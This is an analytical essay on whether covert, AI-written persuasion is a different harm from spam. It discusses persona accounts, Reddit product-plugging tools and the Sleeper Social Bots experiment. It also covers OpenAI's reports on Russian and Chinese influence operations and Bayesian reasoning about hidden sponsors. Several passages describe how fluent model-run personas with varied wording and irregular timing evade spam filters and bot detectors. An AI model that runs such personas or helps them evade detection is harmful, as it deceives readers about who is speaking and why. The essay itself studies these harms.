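# Hidden persuasion in machine-generated content, and whether it is a different harm from spam

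## Spam, low-quality AI text and the claim that hidden persuasion is worse

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text how words tend to follow one another, and can then write new text on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have used such programs to write product reviews, forum replies, news articles and other text that used to need a human author. Most public complaints about this material concern its poor quality and the amount of unwanted text filling the web. Another complaint concerns text that reads well. A seller, political party or state can hide its involvement by having a model write in the voice of an ordinary person. This is covert persuasion, an attempt to change what people believe or do that hides who is behind it or that it is an attempt to persuade. Some critics claim both that covert persuasion is a different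 kind of harm from spam and that it is the greater harm. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the other.

### A thread about sleep

Suppose a woman writes on a health forum that she wakes at three every night, and asks whether any supplement has helped other people. Three of the replies promote products. The first is a line of capital letters with a link to a discount pharmacy, which a program has posted in several thousand other threads the same evening. The second is a supplement company's ad, labeled "Advertisement". The third is a post that a language model wrote for a company that makes magnesium capsules. It appears under the name of Dana, an invented night-shift nurse, who describes two bad years, a melatonin pill that left her groggy and the magnesium capsule that finally let her sleep through the night. The post gives the capsule's ingredients and price correctly, but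 nothing in the thread connects the post to the company.

The company is the post's sponsor, meaning the party whose commercial or political interest the content serves, whether or not that party wrote it. Dana is a persona account, meaning an online account that a person or program runs for a sponsor under an invented identity.

404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* describes ReplyGuy, a product advertised as "the AI that plugs your product on Reddit". The customer enters a company name and web address, and the software suggests keywords. It then finds conversations on Reddit and Twitter and replies from a pool of accounts that ReplyGuy controls. One sample on its site was a long comment about a debt consolidation programme. Reddit had banned most of the accounts that the founder gave as examples.

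A Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media that the company would treat such posts as "spam or content manipulation". The phrase leaves open whether these are the same thing, but Reddit counts them separately. In the transparency report that 404 Media cites, spam made up two-thirds of all takedowns and content manipulation 2.7 percent. Those shares don't measure how common each practice is, because a takedown count includes only what somebody noticed, and Dana is meant to go unnoticed.

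### Varied text without the labour

Programs have posted under invented names for years, but the older ones wrote badly. *Sleeper Social Bots* (Doshi, Novacic and colleagues, 2024) describes them as repeating set patterns of phrase, usually on a single topic, so that anyone who scrolled back through an account's history could tell it was a bot. To show what had changed, the researchers built new bots on a private server of Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. Each bot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and had a persona, a description of a fictional character about 100 words long, which kept its answers to personal questions consistent. The software repeatedly fetched the last thirty or so posts and any notifications, had the model reason about the conversation, and then either acted (a post, a reply, a like) or waited. The researchers gave the bots five falsehoods to spread about a made-up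 ballot measure, and the bots reworded them to suit the conversation. A small university team did this in about six months.

The saving is easiest to see in campaigns that had to fake many authors at once. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. According to *Artificial Personas and Public Discourse*, a January 2020 essay on Schneier on Security, the agency received 22 million comments, perhaps half of them fake. About 1.3 million came from a single template with a few words swapped, and even a casual look showed they were fake. The essay also describes an experiment by Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, who used a text generator to write 1,000 different comments on a Medicaid question. The administrators of Medicaid.gov believed the comments came from real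 people until Weiss told them the truth and asked them to remove the comments.

Before text-generating tools, a sponsor who wanted a thousand distinct voices had to pay people to write them, and tired or hurried writers repeat themselves. In The Atlantic, DiResta, who researches online manipulation, gives the example of the agents who ran a fictitious journalist named "Alice Donovan". They plagiarised other people's work and recycled their own. Investigators came to rely on repeated phrasing as a sign of common authorship. DiResta expected machine-written text to remove that sign and to make the method available to operators far less skilled than the Russian government.

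A campaign can be expensive even when its text is cheap to produce. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) cites experiments in which models running on local machines produced political content at low cost, but cautions that these experiments do not establish what a complete influence campaign would cost. A sponsor still needs accounts that other users and moderators trust. 404 Media also found a trade in old Reddit accounts with good reputations, which suggests that such accounts have become scarce.

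### What counts as spam, and what counts as slop

Spam is unwanted bulk messaging that uses other people's attention for the sender's gain. The historian Finn Brunton, in *Spam: A Shadow History of the Internet* (2013), defines it as using information technology "to exploit existing aggregations of human attention". The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who reviewed the book for Jotwell, explains that spam's bulk depends on the easy copying that computers allow, and that spammers exploit the attention of a large audience that gathered for some other reason. The definition covers more than email. Brunton's examples range from an antiwar message sent to every user of a shared computer system in 1971 to spam in blog comments and on social networks. The forum in the example is also an existing gathering of attention, since people came to talk about sleep and the pharmacy link exploits their presence.

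Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes data for blocking spam, has a narrower test. In *The Spam Definition and Legalization Game* (2003), it defines spam as unsolicited bulk email. "Unsolicited" means that the recipient gave no verifiable permission, and "bulk" means that the message belongs to a larger set, "all having substantively identical content". Spamhaus says its objection depends on whether the recipient agreed to get the message, regardless of what the message says or whether it is true.

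It is unclear whether Dana's post meets either condition. The woman who asked about supplements did invite replies, though presumably from other bad sleepers and not from a company. If the company has a model write a thousand posts like Dana's, each from an invented person with a different job and history of insomnia, whether they count as bulk depends on how "substantively" is interpreted, since the pitch is the same in every post but the sentences are different.

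The word "slop" is much younger in this use. The developer Willison (2024), in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, took it from a post by the Twitter user @deepfates, who had noticed it becoming the word for unwanted machine-generated content, as "spam" had for unwanted email. Willison wrote that not all promotional content is spam and not all AI-generated content is slop, a term he applied to content that is mindlessly generated and thrust upon people who did not ask for it. He treated spam and slop as separate categories that overlap in spam made with AI tools, for which he proposed the word "slom", which has not caught on. In June 2025, Cambridge Dictionary added an AI-related sense of "slop": "content on the internet that is of very low quality", especially when made by artificial intelligence. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) found that people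 on the forum 4chan were using the word from 2010 for films and other culture they thought lazy and all alike.

Slop is low-quality AI-generated content that its makers publish in quantity with little care for whether anyone wants it. This definition depends mostly on quality, and ordinary users seem to judge slop the same way. When Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that mention "AI slop", they found that users judged it first by visible defects, such as merged bodies, plots that jump and an exit sign reading "expror". *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) observes that some AI-generated text does not read as slop and that some human text does.

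Slop is not clearly unwanted, despite its name. Li and Banks open with an AI-made video about a jilted ginger cat that had drawn 186.5 million views. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) argue that slop meets a real demand, because people want more content, and more specialised content, than human makers could profitably supply. They list three features that most slop shares: it looks competent but lacks substance, it takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and it can be mass-produced. Dana's post has at least the last two. It differs from the cat video in that someone wrote it to get the reader to buy something, and it works only if the reader does not know this.

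### The economics of spam

The classic account treats spam's harm as an externality, a cost that senders impose on people outside the transaction. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, a more cautious figure than the $50 billion that others often quoted. They add that the cost would have been much higher if firms had not spent money on filtering. Drawing on work by computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations, they also estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year.

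Dividing the cost by the revenue gives roughly $100 of cost for each dollar of revenue. This probably understates the imbalance, since the revenue is worldwide and before expenses, while the cost is for the United States alone. Spam is still profitable because sending one more message costs almost nothing, so a handful of buyers among millions of recipients can pay for the rest. These are historical figures for email, and the totals should not be applied to machine-written text in 2026, but the structure seems to be the same. *Spam, junk … slop?* (2024), an article from The Guardian, gives a similar account of slop, in which a few visitors who click on the adverts repay the cost of making a page, while the time everyone else loses getting past it far outweighs the maker's profit.

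Measured by wasted time, the pharmacy link does a little harm and no good, since a few hundred people each spend a second or two recognising it and scrolling on. Dana's post does almost no harm by this measure, because the woman who asked the question reads it with interest for a minute and would say the minute was well spent. If the post harms her, it does so through what she then believes about the capsule and perhaps what she buys, which a tally of wasted time doesn't count.

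### What filters look for

Filtering works because spammers have had to keep their costs low, and low-cost methods produce patterns that filters can detect. A program that sends the same message to thousands of places produces repetition, which software can count. It also sends from a limited set of machines, which administrators can block. Its text tends to be crude, with telltale words and little connection to the conversation where it appears. Spammers have tried to counter each of these methods, and they were varying their wording before language models existed. Brunton described spam sent at hundreds of messages a minute, with no two alike. Even so, Grimmelmann writes in a review that reasonably effective filtering, together with the American CAN-SPAM law, ended email spam as a respectable business and left it to criminals. On Reddit, about three-quarters of removals were automatic when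 404 Media published its article.

A model that writes fluent text to fit its surroundings removes the crudeness and most of the visible repetition from spam. The blogger Eden (2026) gives a small, well-documented case in *Sneaky spam in conversational replies to blog posts*. His filter stops a couple of hundred junk comments a day, but it missed three on a post about why it is hard to keep track of where one's friends are. The first summarised the post, the second agreed and likened location sharing to checking the promotions on a casino website, and the third agreed with the second. Each comment had its own email address and a plausible name. Eden says the replies to one another primed him to think the comments were genuine, because he was used to spam that comes singly. He recognised them as spam mostly from evidence outside the text, since all three came from one internet address in the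 Philippines, exactly three minutes apart.

A spammer can fix both of those mistakes. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, note that detectors generally catch coordinated accounts because they behave too much alike to be independent. They warn that model-run personas with varied language and irregular posting times could evade detectors that look for synchrony. Such evasion has happened at moderate scale. The technology site Stuff reports that the bot-detection tool Botometer failed to flag a network of about 1,100 fake accounts on X, which posted machine-generated text mainly about cryptocurrency. Judging by the words alone may be hopeless in some settings. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines could tell fake product reviews written by models from real ones. Still, researchers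 found the 1,100 accounts, and Eden found his casino link. Cases like these show that fluent text defeats particular filters, but not how much gets through, because undetected posts can't be counted.

### The argument in premises

Set out step by step, the case for treating covert persuasion as the worse problem runs as follows.

1. Spam harms people by wasting their attention.
2. Readers and filters can usually recognise spam, and once they recognise it they can discard it.
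3. Covert persuasion looks like what people want to read, so readers do not discard it and filters have little to catch.
4. Covert persuasion shifts what people believe or do towards the sponsor's interest.
5. Therefore covert persuasion is a different kind of harm from spam.
6. Therefore it is also a greater harm.

Several writers make parts of this argument. Doshi and colleagues compare the old bots to video ads, which people skip, and the new ones to influencers paid to slip products into their feeds. Schroeder and colleagues worry about manipulation embedded so deeply that its operators could steer public discussion "almost invisibly over time". On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines that half of a person's online friends, people she has followed for years, are secretly bots run by some company or movement. Nearly everything they post is good, but now and then one of them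 mentions a grandmother who died straight after a vaccination. Alexander says the good posts do the damage, because they earn the trust that the rare planted remark relies on. He also argues that this will happen seldom or never.

Step 6 does not follow from step 5, because two harms can differ in kind whichever is larger, and premises 1 to 4 contain no quantities. To support step 6, the argument needs facts about how many people covert persuasion reaches, how much it influences them and what they lose as a result.

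### What would count against the claim of difference

The claim that hidden persuasion is a different harm from spam fails if Dana's post wrongs the reader only in the way that the pharmacy link does. One argument that it does starts from Spamhaus's emphasis on consent. The woman on the forum agreed to hear from other people who sleep badly, not from a seller, so Dana's post is an unsolicited message like the link, only better made. On this view, only the spammers' skill has changed since 2003. Spammers have also long practised concealment, which supports this view. In Brunton's history, the commercial spammers of the 1990s worked hard to cover their tracks so that their messages would keep getting through. A defender of the claim therefore has to explain what a persona hides that an ordinary spammer does not, and why hiding it does damage.

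The difference would also shrink if crude bulk text changed people's beliefs. Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025), in *Slopaganda*, use the title word to mean unwanted AI-generated content spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. They rely partly on the illusory truth effect, the finding that people rate a statement as truer after encountering it repeatedly. If repetition alone can persuade, premise 1 leaves out part of the harm of spam, and persuasion does not need the disguise that premise 3 describes.

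Some posts are both spam and hidden persuasion. Eden's three comments, for example, were junk with a casino link and also a staged conversation among people who did not exist. Such cases show that one post can both waste attention and deceive, but not that the two are the same wrong.

A more optimistic objection grants that the disguise is new but denies that it hurts anyone. The web comic xkcd imagined spammers whose bots learn to write constructive, helpful comments, and treated this as a victory for the forum. Outside the Beltway's *Constructive Blog Comments* reproduces the comic and its hidden caption, in which someone worries about the people a helpfulness test would exclude, then realizes they are the ones with nothing helpful to add. On this view, if Dana's advice is good, the forum has gained a useful reply and it hardly matters who wrote it. Whether the objection succeeds then depends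 on premise 4, and on whether a reply can be helpful and still influence the reader in a way it would not have if she had known its source.

### What would count against the claim of greater danger

Evidence that covert persuasion rarely changes people's minds, or changes them very little, would refute the claim that it is worse than spam, but not the claim that it is different. Alexander gives reasons to expect small effects. He says the arguments people see depend on media coverage and their own habits, so a million more copies of a bad argument would not change what they see. Online communities already screen newcomers through mutual acquaintances. A company caught using such bots would face a backlash; he writes that he would never buy another Pepsi if a friend of a year turned out to be Pepsi's chatbot. He also expects most such bots to push cryptocurrency scams, since people rarely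 change their minds on the big political questions anyway. He gave a 95 percent probability that, in 2030, fewer than one in ten of his readers would report that a good friend of more than a month had proved or seemed likely to be a chatbot. Some of these reasons apply less to Dana's case, which requires only one reply in one thread and no friendship, and involves a supplement, the sort of minor commercial matter on which Alexander thinks bots have the best chance.

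The claim would also fail if volume alone did more damage than persuasion. Schneier's 2020 essay argued that artificial personas might not tilt a debate to either side but could easily drown it out. Guggenberger and Salib (2023), in *From Fake News to Fake Views*, likewise feared that an endless supply of plausible opinions from fake pundits would crowd out genuine discussion. Some governments flood conversations on purpose. On this view, good writing makes machine text a worse form of spam, because readers can no longer skip it at a glance. Schroeder and colleagues expect both harms, with machine-written spam making human conversation harder to find while coordinated personas distort it.

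The two harms are also hard to rank because they have no common unit. Rao and Reiley could estimate the cost of spam in money because deleting it takes time, which can be valued using wages. The $30 someone wastes on capsules is also a monetary loss, but there is no agreed way to price a slightly warmer opinion of a company or candidate, or the loss of trust among a forum's members. People could reasonably rank the two harms differently on the same evidence, depending on whether they think mainly of money lost or of how far people can trust a stranger's advice.

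## What has to be hidden for persuasion to be covert

Dana's post in the sleep thread hides that she is invented, that a model wrote her words, and that the capsule's maker arranged for them to appear. If the company also runs the accounts that reply that the capsule worked for them too, readers can't tell that one party wrote the whole conversation. Sponsors tend to hide these facts together, so it is hard to tell which one causes the harm.

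### Five facts a sponsor can hide

A persuasive post can hide five things: machine authorship, the speaker's identity, the sponsor, the aim to persuade, and coordination between speakers. It can hide any one of them while being open about the rest.

| The only hidden fact | A reply in the sleep thread that hides it |
|---|---|
| Machine authorship | A sales manager at the company posts under her own name and job title and says she would like people to try the capsule. She does not mention that a model wrote the text. |
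| The speaker's identity | The company posts Dana's story, marked as a paid advertisement that a model helped to write, but lets readers think Dana is a real customer. |
| The sponsor | A real nurse who sleeps badly writes her own post and says she hopes to talk people into buying the capsule. She leaves out that the company pays her. |
| The aim to persuade | A named employee of the company posts a questionnaire on sleep and diet and calls it research. The company wrote the questions to leave people worried that they lack magnesium. |
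| Coordination | Ten real customers, whom nobody pays, recommend the capsule under their own names. They do not say that they agreed in a private chat to answer every new thread about sleep. |

Anyone who reads the paid nurse's post can work out that the capsule's maker would profit from a sale. But the maker would profit from any recommendation, so readers can't work out that it paid for this one. A sponsor stays hidden as long as the audience doesn't know it was involved in the message, even if everyone could name the company that gains.

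Real campaigns usually hide several of these facts. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China. The operators prompted the model in Chinese to write posts criticising American data centers, and posed as Americans from various backgrounds. A reader of those posts would have been wrong about the author, the speaker and the sponsor, and probably about how many people were complaining.

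### Manipulation as hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an account of why hiding an influence wrongs the person being influenced. It was written about targeted online advertising, not language models, but the argument is general.

1. There are two ways to influence someone's decision: change the options, or change how the person understands them. The manager of a car dealership who wants her staff to work late in summer can offer overtime pay. She can also point out that shoppers stay out later on long evenings, so late shifts should earn more commission.
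2. Open influence leaves the deciding to the person who has to decide. This is plainly so when the staff weigh the manager's offer. In a sense it is still so if she threatens to sack them, which is coercion. They have only one acceptable option left, but they understand that, and can explain afterwards why they gave in.
3. People who know that someone is trying to influence them take that into account. They can resist the influence, or go along with it for reasons of their own.
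4. Nobody can do this with an influence they don't know about. They act partly on another person's reasons while believing that the reasons are all theirs.
5. Manipulation is therefore hidden influence. It takes away part of people's authorship of their own decisions, even if the decisions turn out well.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a companion paper by the same three authors, says that such practices can cost people money but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy.

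It isn't obvious what "hidden" means here, since the woman on the forum asked for advice and knows that the replies are influencing her. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a version of this difficulty when he asked whether a government that orders graphic health warnings on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them work, or else count as a manipulator. Susser and colleagues say no, because people act on reliable assumptions, and the ordinary smoker correctly assumes that health officials put the warnings there to discourage smoking. But if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to introduce the warnings, hoping to move people from smoking to drinking, that assumption would be false. The public would rightly feel manipulated, even though the warnings would look the same and be just as accurate.

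Their final definition covers this second route by counting an influence as hidden if the target is unaware of it or if it works by undermining assumptions that usually hold. Dana's post is hidden in the second way. Readers of a health forum can normally assume that someone who describes two years of insomnia has had insomnia, and the company is relying on that assumption.

Susser and colleagues also require intention, so for them an influence that escapes notice by accident is not manipulation. This requirement could be hard to apply to machine-written text. Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, that there is no agreement that such models have intentions. Dana's case avoids the problem because the company intends to sell capsules and to keep its name out of the thread, whether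 or not the model intends anything.

### Manipulation in the open, and secrecy that does no harm

Several philosophers think that people can manipulate one another openly. Robert Noggle holds that manipulating someone means pushing their beliefs, desires or emotions away from the ideal, which for beliefs is truth and for desires is wanting what one has reason to want. This definition doesn't require secrecy, and one of Noggle's examples is Satan tempting Christ in the wilderness. Anne Barnhill's example is a guilt trip. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, and her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear until she cancels. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, gives the example of Zaire, who works in online marketing and sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why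 they appear but still begins to wonder whether she should have children.

Susser and colleagues argue that cases like Noggle's and Barnhill's are not manipulation. They imagine friends who parade fine martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink. They argue that if she truly can't resist, the friends have coerced her. If she can resist and doesn't, she has acted on bad reasons, but she knew what her friends were doing and the choice was hers. This reply stretches the word "coercion" a long way. Janice's father has threatened her with nothing except his own worry, and it would be odd to call her decision either forced or simply her own.

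So the critics are probably right about the word "manipulation", but this matters little here, because covert persuasion is hidden by definition and an open guilt trip is not a case of it. Their examples do show that openness does not make a message innocent. A clearly labelled advert that plays on a parent's fear for a sleepless child could be nastier than Dana's post.

Klenk has another objection, which doesn't depend on intuitions about guilt trips. If manipulation must be hidden, then whether it happened depends on the victim. If a car salesman plays on a customer's pride and she sees through it, then on the hidden-influence account he hasn't manipulated her, although he did exactly what he would have done to a customer who fell for it. Klenk worries that this puts a duty on victims to be alert, and that it encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the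 manipulators. Klenk considers counting attempts as well as successes, but notes that Susser and colleagues have ruled this out, since they say that manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware. Defining covert persuasion as an *attempt* avoids the problem, because Dana's post then qualifies even if its first reader recognises it for what it is.

The opposite objection is that plenty of hidden influence is harmless. Klenk mentions a nurse who assists at an operation. The patient may not notice what the nurse does, but the nurse isn't hiding anything, so the requirement of intention excludes this case. Susser and colleagues give a harder one. A woman who loves martinis plans an evening of drinking, which she agrees she shouldn't do. Her friends know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She reads the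 articles and stays sober. Susser and colleagues say that her friends have manipulated her, and that manipulation always carries a real harm, though a good enough purpose may justify it. They seem right that the friends went behind her back, but it is less clear that this did her much harm, and she might well laugh when she finds out. The xkcd cartoon about helpful spam bots relies on cases like hers. But a supplement company, unlike her friends, has no particular reason to want what she wants.

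Klenk's own theory is that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do something, chooses a method that will work, and does not care whether the method shows the person any reasons for doing it. Dana's post fits this description, since the company chose a nurse's story because stories sell, but so does a good deal of labelled advertising. Klenk's theory may be the better account of manipulation, but it can't explain what separates Dana's post from the supplement ad above it, because that difference has to involve the hidden source.

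### The discovery test

Susser and colleagues often argue by imagining that the target finds out later, as with the cigarette warnings. This suggests that we can test for covert persuasion by asking whether the audience would judge the message differently if it learned who was behind it.

Suppose someone tells the woman which company posted the ordinary spam, the line of capitals with the pharmacy link. She already knew that a stranger wanted to sell her pills, so she learns a name and goes on ignoring the link. The same discovery about the labelled supplement ad also changes nothing, because the label has already told her. With Dana's post, the discovery removes most of what made it worth reading, because the two bad years, the grogginess on melatonin and the full night's sleep were all invented. She can still check the ingredients and the price on the packet. A sponsored statement clearly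 deserves less weight after such a discovery than she gave this one, though how much less is a separate question.

The test applies regardless of how many copies of a message are sent. A fraudster may pose as the recipient's bank in a million emails. These emails are spam by Spamhaus's definition, but anyone who learned who really sent them would treat them very differently.

The test can go wrong in several ways. Readers may change their minds for bad reasons. Some people would think less of a sensible post about sleep if they learned that an immigrant or a supporter of the other party wrote it, but their prejudice does not make the post covert persuasion. The test should therefore depend on what a reader would have good reason to do, which makes it less of a measurement and more of a judgment. Readers may also fail to react when they should. A loyal party supporter might not care when she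 learns that her party wrote the "independent" article she has just shared. And learning about an influence doesn't always undo it, as Zaire's case shows, so a reader who says that the discovery makes no difference to her may be mistaken.

The wording "who was behind it" is also a problem. It doesn't cover the company's questionnaire, where everybody knows who is asking but is deceived about why. It also leads readers to consider one message at a time. The ten customers who agreed to reply together each wrote an honest post, and a reader who looked into any one of them would find a real person who likes the capsule. She would change her view only when she looked at all ten and learned of the private chat. A better version of the test would ask whether she would have good reason to judge the message, or the set of messages, differently if she learned who was behind it and what they wanted.

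### Five hard cases

Persuasion can be covert even when every claim is true. The company's persona account might say only that the capsule contains 200 milligrams of magnesium and that an outside laboratory tested it, and both statements might be correct. Susser and colleagues say that manipulators can use the truth, and they are suspicious of a message from the state of Minnesota that 90 percent of residents pay their taxes, if the state hid its purpose in sending it. The discovery test gives the same result. The woman would still believe the two facts, but she would learn that a seller had chosen them, when she had assumed that a disinterested person thought them worth mentioning. Governments also do this. In its account of the data center posts, OpenAI says that the operators tried to exploit existing public concern about energy prices, and that foreign influence operations have long attached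 themselves to sincerely held beliefs. The posts were covert persuasion even though many of the people with those concerns were real and may have been right.

A paid fan who means every word is harder to classify. He has taken the capsule for a year, would recommend it to his sister, and gets $50 a post. His readers have not been misled about his opinion, but they would still want to know about the money, because it explains why he posts so often and might have kept him quiet if the capsule had stopped working. Hiding the payment seems enough to make the arrangement covert, though the fan is hardly a liar. Sponsors have an obvious reason to look for people like him. *Revealed* (Cristo, 2026) reports that RRN, a Kremlin-backed news site, approached hundreds of commentators who were already friendly to Russia to take part in its disinformation campaigns.

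A dissident who writes under a false name hides only her identity. She says openly that she opposes the government and wants her readers to oppose it too. Provided that she is roughly what she says she is, learning her real name would give them no reason to think differently of her argument, whereas learning that she worked for a foreign ministry would. Withholding a name therefore differs from inventing a life that gives the words authority. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who posed as Chinese immigrants, students and mothers living in the United States to encourage a former Chinese police officer, now living there, to criticise American policy. The same operators tried to harass Chinese political commentators, which illustrates why a dissident might withhold her name. A rule against false names would not distinguish between the dissident and these operators.

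Using a model to word one's own opinion is not covert persuasion. A woman who sleeps badly and whose English is poor might give a model rough notes on her experience, check the result, and post it under her own name. A reader who discovers this might think slightly less of her prose but has no reason to think less of her advice, because it still comes from the person who appeared to give it. The post would start to become covert persuasion if the model added a melatonin pill she never took and she left it in.

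The unpaid enthusiast with fifty accounts is in some ways her opposite. He believes in magnesium, types every word himself, and openly recommends the capsule in each post. Readers who see only one of the accounts lose little by not knowing about the others, but somebody who reads through the forum will count fifty satisfied users where there is one. This is synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree, and he has produced it without a company or a machine. His sincerity doesn't correct the false impression, because readers are mistaken about how many people recommend the capsule, not about whether the recommendations are sincere.

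### The "Dark Clark" operation

In the hard cases so far, the person posting knew something the audience did not, but a case from October 2026 suggests that persuasion can be covert without this. OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to a covert operation run from Russia, which it called "Dark Clark" after one of the operators' fake identities. The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and reached it through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. Their targets included Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the main purpose was to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, though some of the work seemed designed to influence domestic politics.

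The operators ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. They appear to have controlled it through an invented woman, Mia Clark. Lautman (2026) writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that they used her name to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. The researchers were real people in Latin America who interviewed experts and compiled reports. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the center, and much of the material appeared to be the employees' own research rather than machine-written text. OpenAI concluded that the employees "conducted research tasks in good faith" and did not know they were working for Russians.

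The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also used it to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. These fakes were a small share of the work, but some circulated widely enough to prompt official denials. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had been looking for a shortcut, and that the shortcut helped get them caught.

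The operation's widest reach came from a different trick, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) recounts. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they used a fake email address to pose as a regional education authority in Peru and told schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. By the operators' account, some schools did so and sent back photographs. A Peruvian outlet covered one of these events. The story then reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign reaches into public discussion. It was the first operation at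 that level that OpenAI had reported disrupting.

Some of this evidence is second-hand. In reports to their superiors, the operators exaggerated their successes and took credit for events they had not caused. For instance, they claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, which others had already linked to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's operations. OpenAI could not establish whether Politology was behind Dark Clark. No known public response to the Social Research Center's articles compares with the response to the school story, so the center is better evidence of how a sponsor can hide than of how much the sponsor benefits.

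The Social Research Center was an unusually good disguise. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had described another front, the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel. Its roster included at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts who had never heard of it, according to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. Much of its scholarship appeared to be copied. A suspicious reader could have exposed the institute by emailing one of its listed experts or searching for a paragraph of its text. The same checks would have made the Social Research Center look more credible, because its researchers would have answered the email and truthfully confirmed that they had done the work.

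The people who paid the researchers were attempting covert persuasion, but the researchers were not, since they concealed nothing they knew. Suppose a reader learns that Russian operatives commissioned an article on Indian traders in Lima. She has no reason to discard the interviews, but she does have reason to ask why the operatives wanted the article and whether they meant to use the center's reputation to promote something else later. The researchers were in a similar position, since they would presumably have judged Mia Clark's job offer differently if they had known who sent it.

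### Which hidden facts count

No single one of the five facts has to be hidden for persuasion to be covert. Nobody pays the enthusiast with fifty accounts, so there is no sponsor to hide. The Social Research Center's articles were written by people who did not disguise themselves, and the company's questionnaire had a sponsor that everyone could see. In all three cases, though, the audience is wrong about who is behind the message or what they want from it, and would have good reason to judge the message differently if it knew. Both conditions seem necessary for persuasion to be covert.

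Hiding a sponsor is enough to make persuasion covert if the sponsor is using the message to persuade. Hiding the aim is also enough, and the questionnaire does this. Hiding coordination is enough when readers treat the number of voices as evidence, as they usually do with reviews and public comments. A false identity is enough only when it lends the message support, as "night-shift nurse who couldn't sleep" does for Dana. A dissident's made-up surname isn't enough, because it adds no support to her argument.

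Hiding machine authorship is never enough by itself to make persuasion covert, as the woman with rough notes shows. This is true even of testimonials, where machine authorship can seem to matter most because a model has never had a sleepless night. A human copywriter who invented Dana would mislead readers in the same way, because Dana still wouldn't exist. Knowing whether a machine wrote something can still help readers judge how much somebody cared. People tend to read a long, careful comment as a sign that somebody cared enough to write it, and the Medicaid officials who received Max Weiss's thousand comments were wrong about how many people had. Honest people who use models make that sign slightly less reliable for everyone, but they don't deceive anybody about who is speaking.

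Models make text easy to produce, which is a good reason to worry about them, but that doesn't mean machine authorship is what wrongs the reader. OpenAI said that Dark Clark and an Iranian operation it exposed the same day "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". A law that required only a label on machine-written text would apply to the woman who had a model tidy her English, but would miss most of what the Social Research Center published.

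## Why a hidden interest misleads even when every statement is true

The woman on the sleep forum has never taken the magnesium capsule, so she has to learn about it from people who say they have. A favourable post should change her opinion only to the extent that someone was more likely to write it if the capsule works than if it doesn't. If the post would have appeared either way, it shouldn't change her opinion, however accurate it is.

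Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, turns this into arithmetic. It is simplest to use with odds. The odds that the capsule is good are the probability that it is good divided by the probability that it is useless, so an even chance means odds of 1. After reading a post, she multiplies her odds by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the post was in the two cases:

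odds after reading = odds before reading × (probability of the post if the capsule is good ÷ probability of the post if it is useless)

To turn odds back into a probability, she divides the odds by one plus the odds, so odds of 3 become a probability of 3/4.

### Five favourable posts

Suppose the capsule is either good or useless, and she at first thinks the two equally likely. An honest user praises it with probability 0.8 if it is good. If it is useless, the probability is still 0.4, because some people will sleep better that month anyway and credit the capsule. One honest favourable post therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2, which raises her probability that the capsule is good from 50 to 67 percent.

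The five users' reports are independent if, for a capsule of a given quality, what one user writes doesn't change the probability of what the others write. If so, she can multiply the five ratios. Her odds become 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32, so the probability that the capsule is good is 32/33, or about 97 percent.

Now suppose the seller wrote all five posts. A seller praises the capsule whether or not it works, so the probability of five favourable posts is 1 in both cases, the ratio is 1/1, and she should stay at 50 percent. If she thinks the posts are honest, she will reach 97 percent. Her calculation will be correct, but it will use the wrong probabilities because she is mistaken about who wrote the posts.

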